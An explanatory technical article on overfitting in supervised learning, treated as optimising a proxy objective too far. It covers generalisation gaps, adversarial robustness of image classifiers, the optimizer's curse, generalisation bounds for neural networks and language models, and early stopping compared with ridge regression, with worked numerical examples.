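# Overfitting as over-optimisation in supervised learning: generalisation, adversarial vulnerability and proxy objectives

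## What training optimises and what it is meant to achieve

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns to predict labels from labelled examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a medical classifier learns from scans that a radiologist has read. The people who build such a model want good predictions on new inputs, since they already know the answers for the examples. Training can use only those examples, however, and a model can overfit, which means fitting them more closely than the underlying pattern warrants.

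Suppose a small image classifier sorts pictures of handwritten digits into 3s and 7s. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the classifier receives a list of 784 numbers between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (full ink). It combines these numbers using adjustable parameters, called weights, and outputs a probability that the picture shows a 7. If the probability is above one half, it answers 7. Training adjusts the weights until most of its answers on the labelled pictures are right.

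To do this by computer, the builders have to express "mostly right" as a number. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average penalty is the error rate. The builders care about the expected loss on a new picture from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of writers, pens and scanners that produced the pictures they collected. This is the true loss, also called the population risk. It need not be zero even for the best possible classifier, since some people write 3s that nobody could tell from 7s.

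### Two substitutions before training starts

Nobody can compute the true loss. Doing so would take the probability of every possible picture together with its label, and no such table exists. So the builders make a first substitution and let a finite sample stand in for the distribution. They collect n labelled pictures and average the loss over them:

training loss = (1/n) × [loss on picture 1 + loss on picture 2 + … + loss on picture n]

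The training loss, or empirical risk, is something a computer can evaluate and therefore something it can minimise. It is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the goal it stands for. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a study of how small neural networks train, has the whole difficulty in one line: "even if our goal is to minimize R, we can only compute L", where R is the true loss and L the loss on the sample. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and a trivial identity ties them together:

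true loss = training loss + generalisation gap

A low true error requires both terms on the right to be small. A classifier that answers "3" to every picture is useless, yet it has almost no gap because it does equally badly on training pictures and new ones. A program that stores every training picture and guesses on anything else has a training error of zero but a true error near one half.

The second substitution is in the penalty, where developers minimise a smooth surrogate loss instead of the error rate. Most training uses some version of gradient descent, which works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. This does not work with the error rate, because moving a weight by a millionth will in all likelihood not change how any picture is classified, so the slope is zero.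 Searching for the lowest error rate by other means is also hard. The problem is NP-hard even for linear rules, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

The usual training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) and 4.61 for a confident mistake (p = 0.01). With two classes, the answer changes from wrong to correct as p passes 0.5, but the loss barely changes, falling from 0.71 at p = 0.49 to 0.67 at p = 0.51.

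The surrogate loss and the error rate usually fall together, but they can diverge. The classifier might get 2 pictures out of 100 wrong, giving the correct label a probability of 0.4 in both cases. If further training made it more confident on every picture, those two probabilities might drop to 0.01. The error rate would stay at 2%, but the change on those two pictures alone would add about 0.07 to the average loss.

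A larger sample helps with the first substitution, because the average over many random pictures lies closer to the true average. It doesn't help with the second, the use of cross-entropy in place of the error rate. Cross-entropy is a good surrogate because, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it shares a best solution with the error rate. But no training run has unlimited data or reaches that solution.

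### Estimating the true loss

Developers cannot measure the true loss directly, so they estimate it on pictures not used in training. With 10,000 labelled pictures, they might train on 8,000 and set aside 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, developers use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between variants of the model, such as those trained with different settings. They use the test set at the end to estimate how well the chosen model will do in future, and the notes warn against trying many alternatives on it.

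Because the weights depend on the pictures in the training set, the training error is "a biased estimate" of the true error, as *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) similarly notes that the standard statistical results by which a sample average approaches the true average do not hold when the same data produced the model being evaluated.

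People often define the generalisation gap as test error minus training error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects that this difference is only an estimate of the gap, and that treating it as the gap itself can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data, or a change in the distribution. With the 1,000 test pictures in the running example, an error rate of 3% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a change from 30 mistakes to 31 is well within the noise.

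### Two meanings of overfitting

The word "overfitting" is used for two different events, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. The figures below are invented but follow a typical pattern. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and both losses are cross-entropy.

| Epoch | Training loss | Test loss | Estimated gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 9.0% |
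| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3.0% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 3.1% |

In one sense of the word, a model overfits when its training score is much better than its test score. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* uses the word this way, as does *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a particle-physics paper that describes an overfitted model as one that has learned its training set "too well". By this standard, the classifier overfits more with every row of the table. Overfitting in this sense has no sharp starting point, so somebody has to decide how large a gap between the scores is too large.

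In the other sense, a model overfits when its test score gets worse while its training score keeps improving. *Forget Me Not* (2025) gives this as the textbook definition. In the table, this happens only after epoch 20, when the test loss starts to rise. Developers often stop training near that point, which is called early stopping. They would use the validation set to find it, so that the test set doesn't influence training.

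Epoch 20 shows why the difference matters. Its gap is seven times that of epoch 1, so the model has overfitted a good deal in the first sense, yet it is the best model in the table. Stopping at epoch 1 to get the smallest gap would have meant accepting three times as many mistakes. In the last two rows, the test loss rises by more than half while the test error barely changes. Whether the classifier got worse there depends on whether its users need only the answer or also a probability they can trust.

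The term "overfitting" is also used in other senses. *What is overfitting* (2021), a short abstract on the philosophy of the subject, lists adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting among recent coinages, and says it is often unclear which basic concept they build on. One of the basic concepts it identifies is based on simplicity, where a complicated model overfits if a simpler one generalises better in the same setting. Identifying this kind of overfitting requires comparing two models, so a single model's loss curve is not enough.

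### Overfitting as a proxy optimised too far

A model's builders want a low true loss. They cannot optimise it directly, so they optimise the training loss, which tracks it well enough at first. Past some point, reducing the training loss further stops lowering the true loss and may raise it. Overfitting can therefore be described as optimising a proxy too far. It is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

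Researchers often describe overfitting as excessive optimisation. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) first trained networks in the ordinary way, then switched to a sampling procedure that let the weights move around. The training loss rose while the validation loss stayed the same. The paper inferred that the first phase had "minimized the training loss excessively", meaning that some of the fit to the training data had not improved performance on held-out data.

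Early in training, optimising the proxy usually brings the goal closer. *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (2025) asserts that the closer a method comes to solving the training problem, the further it gets from solving the test problem, but this is wrong as a general rule. The loss curves in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), another physics paper, are more representative. The validation loss falls with the training loss, then flattens, and only later begins to rise.

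The description also fits only one of the two meanings, because over-optimisation requires that the goal has stopped improving or started to get worse, and a widening gap does not establish that. In the table, the training loss becomes a poorer measure of the true loss from the first epoch on, yet it remains worth minimising for twenty epochs. Whether and when the true loss starts to rise varies from model to model. Some models fit every training example, wrong labels included, and still predict well.

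### Adversarial examples and robust error

Unlike the new pictures discussed so far, an adversarial example does not come from the same source as the old ones. It is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, typically while a person would still read it correctly. The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces early cases to 2004 work on linear spam filters.

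"Slightly" is usually defined by a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A budget can't be interpreted without its norm, because the same change can have different sizes in different norms. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.25 in that norm allows every pixel of the digit picture to become lighter or darker by up to a quarter of the full range. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 7 if all 784 pixels change by 0.25.

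The robust error is the error rate when an attacker may change every input within the budget. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier answers correctly for every permitted change to it. Making no change is permitted, so the robust error can never be lower than the ordinary error, but it can be much higher. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a simple linear classifier on the task of the running example, telling 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the ordinary pictures wrong. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raised the loss, the error rate rose to 99%. A person can still read digits changed this much, because the pictures are close to pure black and white and the strokes remain visible.

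A classifier can have a low test error and a high robust error because the two are measured on different points. Test error is measured at one point for each picture, the scanned image itself. Robust error is measured over a box of points around that image, in 784 dimensions, and a single misclassified point anywhere in the box counts as an error. Almost none of these points look like anything a pen and scanner would produce, so they have almost no weight in the distribution, and getting them wrong barely affects the test error.

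A larger test set would not reveal a model's vulnerability to adversarial changes in its inputs, and neither would the true loss, even if it could be computed. This vulnerability can arise even when the training loss is a good proxy, because the goal it stands for does not account for an attacker. Goodfellow and his co-authors observe that ordinary supervised training does not specify resistance to such changes, and that the training procedure has to encode it somehow.

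The attack on their linear classifier was provably the most damaging one within the budget, so 99% is the robust error itself. For deep networks nobody can search the whole box, so experimenters report the error under a stated attack, which can only understate the robust error. The understatement is sometimes large. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team got around 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each. Researchers now tend to use several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly both untouched and under each of four attacks. It also reports results under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks widely regarded as the most reliable test.

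The budget is also a convention, and real attackers can ignore it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages where investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing minimal perturbations.

The two kinds of error remain far apart on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 98 models trained adversarially, that is, on perturbed inputs to lower the robust error. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in the maximum norm, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. On average, these models classified 87.5% of untouched photographs correctly and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model scored 93.6% and 75.3%. The best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5%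 on untouched photographs.

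## Why the best-scoring model looks better than it is

Training compares many candidate models, one for each possible setting of the weights, and keeps the one that scores best on a single sample. That model's score usually overstates how well it will do on new examples, even if each candidate's score, taken alone, was a fair estimate.

A candidate's score on the sample has two parts:

training score = true score + sampling error

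The sampling error depends on which examples happened to land in the sample. For one model chosen in advance, it averages zero over repeated samples. When many candidates compete, one can rank first because its true score is high, because the sample happened to favour it, or both. Picking the highest score therefore also selects for favourable error, so the winner's sampling error averages more than zero. On a fresh sample, the winner's error averages zero again, so its score falls on average.

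### A contest between guessers

The effect is easiest to see when the candidates differ only by luck. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label 1,000 pictures of 3s and 7s by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard deviation of a single score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so most of them score between 47% and 53%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier scores about 55%. A single classifier would do that well less than once in a thousand tries, so anyone who saw only the best one might conclude that it had learned something, even though it would label only about half of new pictures correctly.

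With 100,000 pictures the standard deviation shrinks tenfold, to about 0.16 points. The winner is still about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, but that is now only half a point, so it scores about 50.5%. The number of candidates has a much weaker effect than the number of pictures. The best of a million guessers on the original 1,000 pictures would score nearly 58%, less than three points above the best of a thousand.

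Gradient descent selects among possible models, even though it doesn't compare a set of candidates directly. It follows the slope of the training loss, which reflects both the real pattern and chance features of the sample, so each step fits a little of both. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same point about any search that maximises an imperfect estimate.

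### How large the gap can get

The contest has a general version, the finite-class bound. Suppose the builders fix a list of N models before seeing the sample, the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance that a given model's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than ε at no more than exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the N models is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

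true loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For the 1,000 guessers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.0 points. The corresponding bound on the average gap is √(ln N / 2n), or 5.9 points, and the actual average is 5.1. The bound is close here because the guessers' errors are independent. If the candidates were near-copies, their errors would be highly correlated and the real gap would be far smaller than the bound.

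For models that predict a number instead of a class, there is an exact formula. Suppose each label yᵢ is some function of the input plus independent noise with variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. Now draw fresh labels at the same inputs. The statistician Bradley Efron called the expected error on the fresh labels minus the expected training error the "optimism" of the fit. As Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, set out, it equals

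optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The proof expands the two squared errors. Everything cancels on average except the product of label and prediction, because the training label helped to determine the prediction and the fresh label could not have done so. If the model simply predicts the average of the n training labels, each label shifts that prediction by 1/n of its own noise, and the optimism is 2σ²/n. For least-squares linear regression with p parameters it is 2σ²p/n, as long as no input duplicates a combination of the others. The true relationship does not have to be linear.

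The number of parameters is a poor guide to optimism when the data also determine which parameters to include. Dividing the summed covariances by σ² gives the "degrees of freedom", the effective number of parameters. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, simulated a procedure that searched ten candidate inputs for the best-fitting subset, using 20 examples. When it kept slightly fewer than three inputs on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom, so its optimism was about three times what you would expect from the final model's size. In another case, with 100 inputs and labels that were pure noise, the search alone added nearly 50 degrees of freedom at worst. The lasso also selects inputs, but it shrinks their coefficients towards zero. Its degrees of freedom equal the average number of inputs it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom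 added by the search.

A more general limit depends on how much the trained model reveals about its sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, measure this by the mutual information I between the sample and the model, which is zero when the model gives no clue to the sample. For independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that

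size of the expected gap ≤ √(I / 2n)

The result also holds for unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It concerns the average over many samples, so a single training run can do worse.

Naming one winner out of N reveals at most ln N units of information, which again gives the finite-class bound of 5.9 points. If the procedure only ever chose between two of the thousand guessers, the information would be at most ln 2 and the limit would fall to 1.9 points, however many candidates were listed. The mutual-information bound can therefore reflect how a model was trained as well as which models were possible. But *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that, with continuous data and weights, the mutual information is infinite and the bound useless if training involves no randomness. Xu and Raginsky suggest rounding the weights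 or adding noise to the training procedure.

### What makes the true loss rise

All three results concern the gap, which selection alone can widen without changing the true loss. Picking the best of a million guessers instead of a thousand makes the winner's score more misleading, but its true accuracy is still 50%.

A larger search can lead to a worse choice when poor candidates greatly outnumber good ones. If two classifiers with a true accuracy of 53% are added to the thousand guessers, the higher-scoring of the two will score about 54% on average and the best guesser about 55%, and a guesser will have the top score roughly four times in five. With only ten guessers, one of the good classifiers would usually have the top score. The extra guessers make the good classifiers harder to find but don't change their true accuracy. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction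 Algorithms*, attribute three faults of learning algorithms to unadjusted comparisons like these: overfitting, choosing the wrong input variable, and "oversearching", where a longer search ends with a worse model.

Linear regression shows how the fitted model itself can get worse. Imagine fitting it again and again on different samples. The bias is the squared distance between its average prediction and the right one. The variance is how much its predictions scatter from sample to sample. The expected true loss is the sum of three terms:

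true loss = noise + bias + variance

Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of a least-squares fit is σ²p/n, so each added parameter raises it by σ²/n. The same parameter also lowers the training loss by σ²/n by fitting noise, and these two effects together give the factor of two in the optimism formula. Adding a parameter improves predictions on fresh labels only if it reduces squared bias by more than σ²/n.

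New inputs make the variance larger still. Rosset and Tibshirani's formulas imply a total variance of σ²p/(n − p − 1) when the inputs are normally distributed and the linear model is correct. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, this variance is 0.11 for ten parameters and 1.02 for fifty.

The table shows an invented case with 100 examples and noise of variance 1. A long list of independent, normally distributed inputs runs from most to least useful, and the jth input adds 1/j² to the variance of the label. The model uses the first p inputs. The rest act as extra noise, which makes the variance slightly higher than the formula gives.

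| Inputs used (p) | Training loss | Bias | Variance | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 2.06 |

Down the whole table, the training loss falls and the gap between it and the true loss widens, but the true loss keeps improving until the model has about nine inputs. Going from five inputs to ten removes 0.09 of bias and adds 0.06 of variance, so the true loss falls. Going from ten to twenty removes only 0.05 of bias and adds 0.14 of variance, so it rises. At fifty inputs the model fits its sample about twice as closely as at ten, but its predictions are much worse.

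Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, likewise found that the best number of inputs is a small fraction of the number of examples. The results in the table depend on the useful inputs coming first, which requires knowing which inputs are useful. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, study problems with many inputs that are individually too weak to choose between reliably. In such problems, the true loss can fall again once the parameters outnumber the examples, a pattern called double descent.

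### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same selection effect when they compare investments or projects. They estimate the value of each option, choose the option with the highest estimate, and on average get less than they expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With thirty such options, it would be about 2.

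The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because picking the best one then depends less on luck. It shrinks fairly slowly, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time and should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At three standard deviations, the analyst picks correctly 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

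Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of what a choice will bring, and that the choice itself may still be good. In machine learning, the training loss of the selected model corresponds to the analyst's estimate, and the generalisation gap corresponds to the disappointment.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst starts from a prior expectation of what such options are worth and pulls each estimate towards it, pulling noisier estimates further. Someone who knew that the coin-tossing classifiers were all guessing would pull every score back to 50%. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, the adjustment changes the predicted value of the winner but not which option wins.

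Noise is more dangerous when it differs between options. Arbital describes ten options, five of them truly worth $10 with an error of $2 in each estimate, and five truly worth −$20 with an error of $100. One of the bad five will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing the maximum does worse than choosing at random. Adjusting for the noise would fix this, but only if the analyst knows how noisy each estimate is. Arbital warns that a wide search would also select options that look good because of mistakes in the prior or the assumed variances. The shape of the error distribution also matters, and the discussion of Goodhart's law will return to heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are relatively common.

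The problem is milder when all candidates are scored on the same sample. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of any fixed model's average loss over n examples is at most 0.5/√n, so no candidate's score can be fifty times as uncertain as a typical one. The larger risk in training comes from the number of candidates.

### Why worst-case bounds fail for large networks

A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so even a neural network belongs to a finite class and the finite-class bound applies to it. But the bound is usually vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than guessing would achieve. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s has 785 weights of 32 bits each, which gives 2 to the power 25,120 possible settings. With 8,000 training pictures, the bound on its average gap is 104 percentage points. A small network with one layer of 100 hidden units has about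 79,000 weights, and its bound exceeds 1,000 points.

These bounds are so loose because they cover every model in the class, including models that memorise the sample and fail everywhere else, even if training never reaches them. The calculation also counts two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight as separate candidates, although their sampling errors are almost identical. More refined measures of a class, such as the VC dimension (the largest number of points its models can label in every possible way), still usually grow with the number of weights.

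Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares and one fitted with a strong penalty on large weights can have the same class-wide complexity, although the penalised one follows its sample much less closely. Degrees of freedom do distinguish these two, but every model that fits its n labels exactly has n degrees of freedom, whether it behaves smoothly or wildly between the training points. The classical formula uses fresh labels at the training inputs, where all such models make the same errors, so it misses the differences that appear only at new inputs.

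Builders who only want to know how good a model is can avoid all this by testing it on held-out examples. Once training has produced one model, N is 1, and 1,000 fresh examples give a margin of 3.9 points at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. A bound computed from the training set is still useful because, unlike a test score, it could help explain why a network generalises.

In PAC-Bayes, the most successful approach so far, researchers assign each possible model its own probability P before seeing the sample. In the bound, −ln P then replaces ln N, apart from some smaller terms. If they give higher probabilities to models with shorter descriptions, −ln P is about C × ln 2 for a model that takes C bits to write down. A huge network can then have a useful bound if training changed it in a way that takes few bits to describe.

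*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces non-vacuous bounds from a small network for handwritten digits in 2017 to large language models in 2024. It objects that many of them hold only for an altered model. One bound for Llama 2, for example, applies to a version whose weights had been cut to two bits each, and need not hold for the original. The paper offers bounds for unmodified trained networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies the case where the weights stay fixed and only the wording of the prompt is optimised. The number of possible prompts is still enormous, so the paper uses a more informative prior over them to obtain its bounds.

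A bound can also be non-vacuous and still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of weights with a count of active features from a learned dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, guessing uniformly at the next token gives a loss of 15.6 bits. The measured loss was 7.4 bits and the bound was 14.8. With a smaller calibration set, the bound rose to 20.1, worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was further below the guessing loss, at 13.6 bits against 18.0, but the measured loss was only 6.4.

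Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came much closer. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning raises a reward instead of lowering a loss on labels, but the bound has the same basic form. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a heavily restricted "student" to imitate it and rounded each of the student's few adjustable numbers to one of five values. The theorem permits this because the bound depends on the final model's description and score, not on how the researchers found it.

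The resulting guarantees lay within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. Compression made these guarantees possible. By the finite-class formula, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe lowers the guarantee by about 6 points on 450,000 problems, roughly the size of the mathematics set. Describing all four billion weights at 16 bits each would lower it by more than 20,000 points. Even the smallest conventional adapter, a compact set of extra weights, gave vacuous bounds on the same model.

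The guarantee covers only the students, which kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance. It also assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

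## What changes as training continues

The same model can overfit a little or a lot, depending on how long it trains. One step of gradient descent barely changes the weights, but after a million steps the model may fit every training example. Training time is therefore a natural measure of how hard the builders have optimised their proxy. For linear regression, a short calculation gives the exact effect of extra training.

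### Strong patterns first, noise later

Consider a linear model whose weights all start at zero, trained on n examples by gradient descent on half the average squared error (the half cancels a factor of two later). The inputs are usually correlated, so the first step is to rotate them into uncorrelated directions, called principal components. Let s be the variance of the training inputs along one of these directions. In pictures of digits, the slant of the strokes might be a high-variance direction, and a faint pattern in a few edge pixels a low-variance one.

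Let b be the coefficient that a full least-squares fit would give this direction, and w its coefficient at the moment. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −s(b − w), so if the steps are small,

dw/dt = s(b − w), and therefore w(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) × b

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The directions do not affect each other. Each coefficient approaches its least-squares value at a rate equal to s, so a direction with a hundred times the variance gets there a hundred times faster.

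The least-squares value b is itself partly wrong. It equals the true coefficient β plus an error from the noise in the labels, with variance σ²/(ns), and training moves w towards both parts at the same speed. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, work out the resulting error at every moment of training. For fresh labels at the training inputs, it comes to

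true loss = σ² + sum over directions of [sβ² × e^(−2st) + (σ²/n) × (1 − e^(−st))²]

The first term in the bracket is signal the model has not yet learned, which shrinks towards zero. The second is noise the model has fitted, which grows from zero to σ²/n. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping time for a single direction, ln(1 + nsβ²/σ²)/s. If a direction contains no signal, this time is zero and every step along it makes the model worse.

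The table shows an invented case with 100 examples and noise of variance 1. Ten strong directions have variance 1, and each contributes 0.1 to the label's variance. Forty weak directions have variance 0.01 and are unrelated to the label.

| Training time t | Training loss | Signal still missed | Noise fitted, strong directions | Noise fitted, weak directions | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
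| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.26 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.46 |

By t = 3 the model has learned nearly all of the signal and has hardly moved in the weak directions. After that, almost all of the fall in training loss comes from fitting noise, and the true loss climbs towards 1.50, the value for a full least-squares fit with fifty inputs. Stopping at t = 3 does as well as a regression on the ten useful directions alone, without requiring anyone to know which ones they are. This works because the signal lies in the directions with the most variance. If the useful directions were the weak ones, gradient descent would fit the noise in the strong ones first, and stopping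 early would leave the signal unlearned.

Overfitting can do more damage when new inputs vary strongly along directions in which the training sample varies little. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) study inputs that vary equally in every direction, so a direction shows little variation only because of the particular sample. The model estimates the coefficient for such a direction badly, while new examples vary along it as much as along any other. These directions are learned last and do the most harm. They are most common when the model has about as many weights as there are examples, which is where Advani and Saxe find the largest late rise in true loss. Making the model smaller or larger reduces this rise. If the weights outnumber the examples, the sample does not vary at all in some directions, and training never changes the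 weights along them.

Advani and Saxe also point out that this kind of overtraining requires reusing examples. With new examples at every step, training would follow an unbiased estimate of the slope of the true loss, however long it went on.

### Early stopping and the ridge penalty

Ridge regression limits the fit in a different way. It adds a penalty to the average squared error, λ times the sum of the squared weights, and then minimises the total. In each direction, the fitted coefficient is a fraction of the least-squares one:

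- ridge penalty λ: s / (s + λ)
- gradient descent stopped at time t: 1 − e^(−st)

If λ = 1/t, both fractions are close to 1 in directions with variance far above λ and close to 0 in directions with variance far below it. In the example, stopping at t = 10 fits the strong directions completely and the weak ones by 9.5%, while a ridge penalty of 0.1 fits the strong directions by 91% and the weak ones by 9.1%. The true loss is 1.10 with early stopping and 1.09 with the ridge penalty.

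Ali and his co-authors prove that, at any training time t, the error of the stopped model's coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The factor is at most 1.22 if both methods are tuned optimally and the true coefficients are equally likely to point in any direction.

Ridge compares less favourably with gradient descent when the signal is uneven. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, whenever the linear model is correct, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is at most a constant factor worse than ridge. On some problems, ridge with the best possible λ is worse than gradient descent by a factor that grows with the sample size. A constant factor can still matter, since *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds a setting where ridge with the best penalty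 is nearly efficient and gradient descent with the best stopping time is not.

In neural networks, the method most similar to the ridge penalty is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Developers often combine it with early stopping, which takes little compute because one run passes through every possible stopping time. However, in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) warn that the best epoch in one run may not be the best in the next, since training is partly random.

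Large networks do not always need early stopping, even with noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tested the networks on new photographs of cats and dogs. In small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. In large, deep networks it hardly rose, and the best test results came after the network had fitted every random label. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

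Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory covers a simpler case, a model with fixed features, and its formulas closely resemble the ones above. Part of the model learns the shared rule, and another part can fit single examples with little effect on other predictions. Let c be the strength of the second part relative to the first. At the end of training, the model has fitted the shared rule in each direction by a fraction s/(s + c), exactly as it would with a ridge penalty of c. Stopping early helps if this built-in penalty is too weak; otherwise, the test error falls until the end of training. They leave open how a deep network comes to have a similar structure.

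### Lower loss without better answers

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, unlike squared error, which is zero when every prediction equals its label. Suppose a classifier of 3s and 7s gets every training picture right. Its last layer produces a score, positive for 7 and negative for 3, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant k > 1 multiplies every score by k. The classifier's answers stay the same, but it now gives every training picture's correct label a higher probability. This lowers the training loss, and gradient descent can keep lowering it this way forever.

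The effect on new pictures is different, because some of them are misclassified. If m is the size of the original score, the loss is

- correct answer: ln(1 + e^(−km)), which shrinks towards zero as k grows
- wrong answer: ln(1 + e^(km)), which grows roughly in proportion to k

Suppose every training picture has a score of size 3 on the correct side. 97% of the test pictures have the same score, and the other 3% have a score of size 1 on the wrong side.

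| Scale k | Training loss | Test loss | Test error | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.087 | 3% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.066 | 3% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.121 | 3% | 98% |
| 8 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.240 | 3% | 99.97% |

Some enlargement is useful, since at k = 1 the classifier gives its correct answers too low a probability. Beyond about k = 2 the true loss rises while the error rate stays the same. In a real network the other weights keep changing too, so the error rate can improve while the test loss gets worse. Larger scores also change more when the input changes slightly, which matters for adversarial examples.

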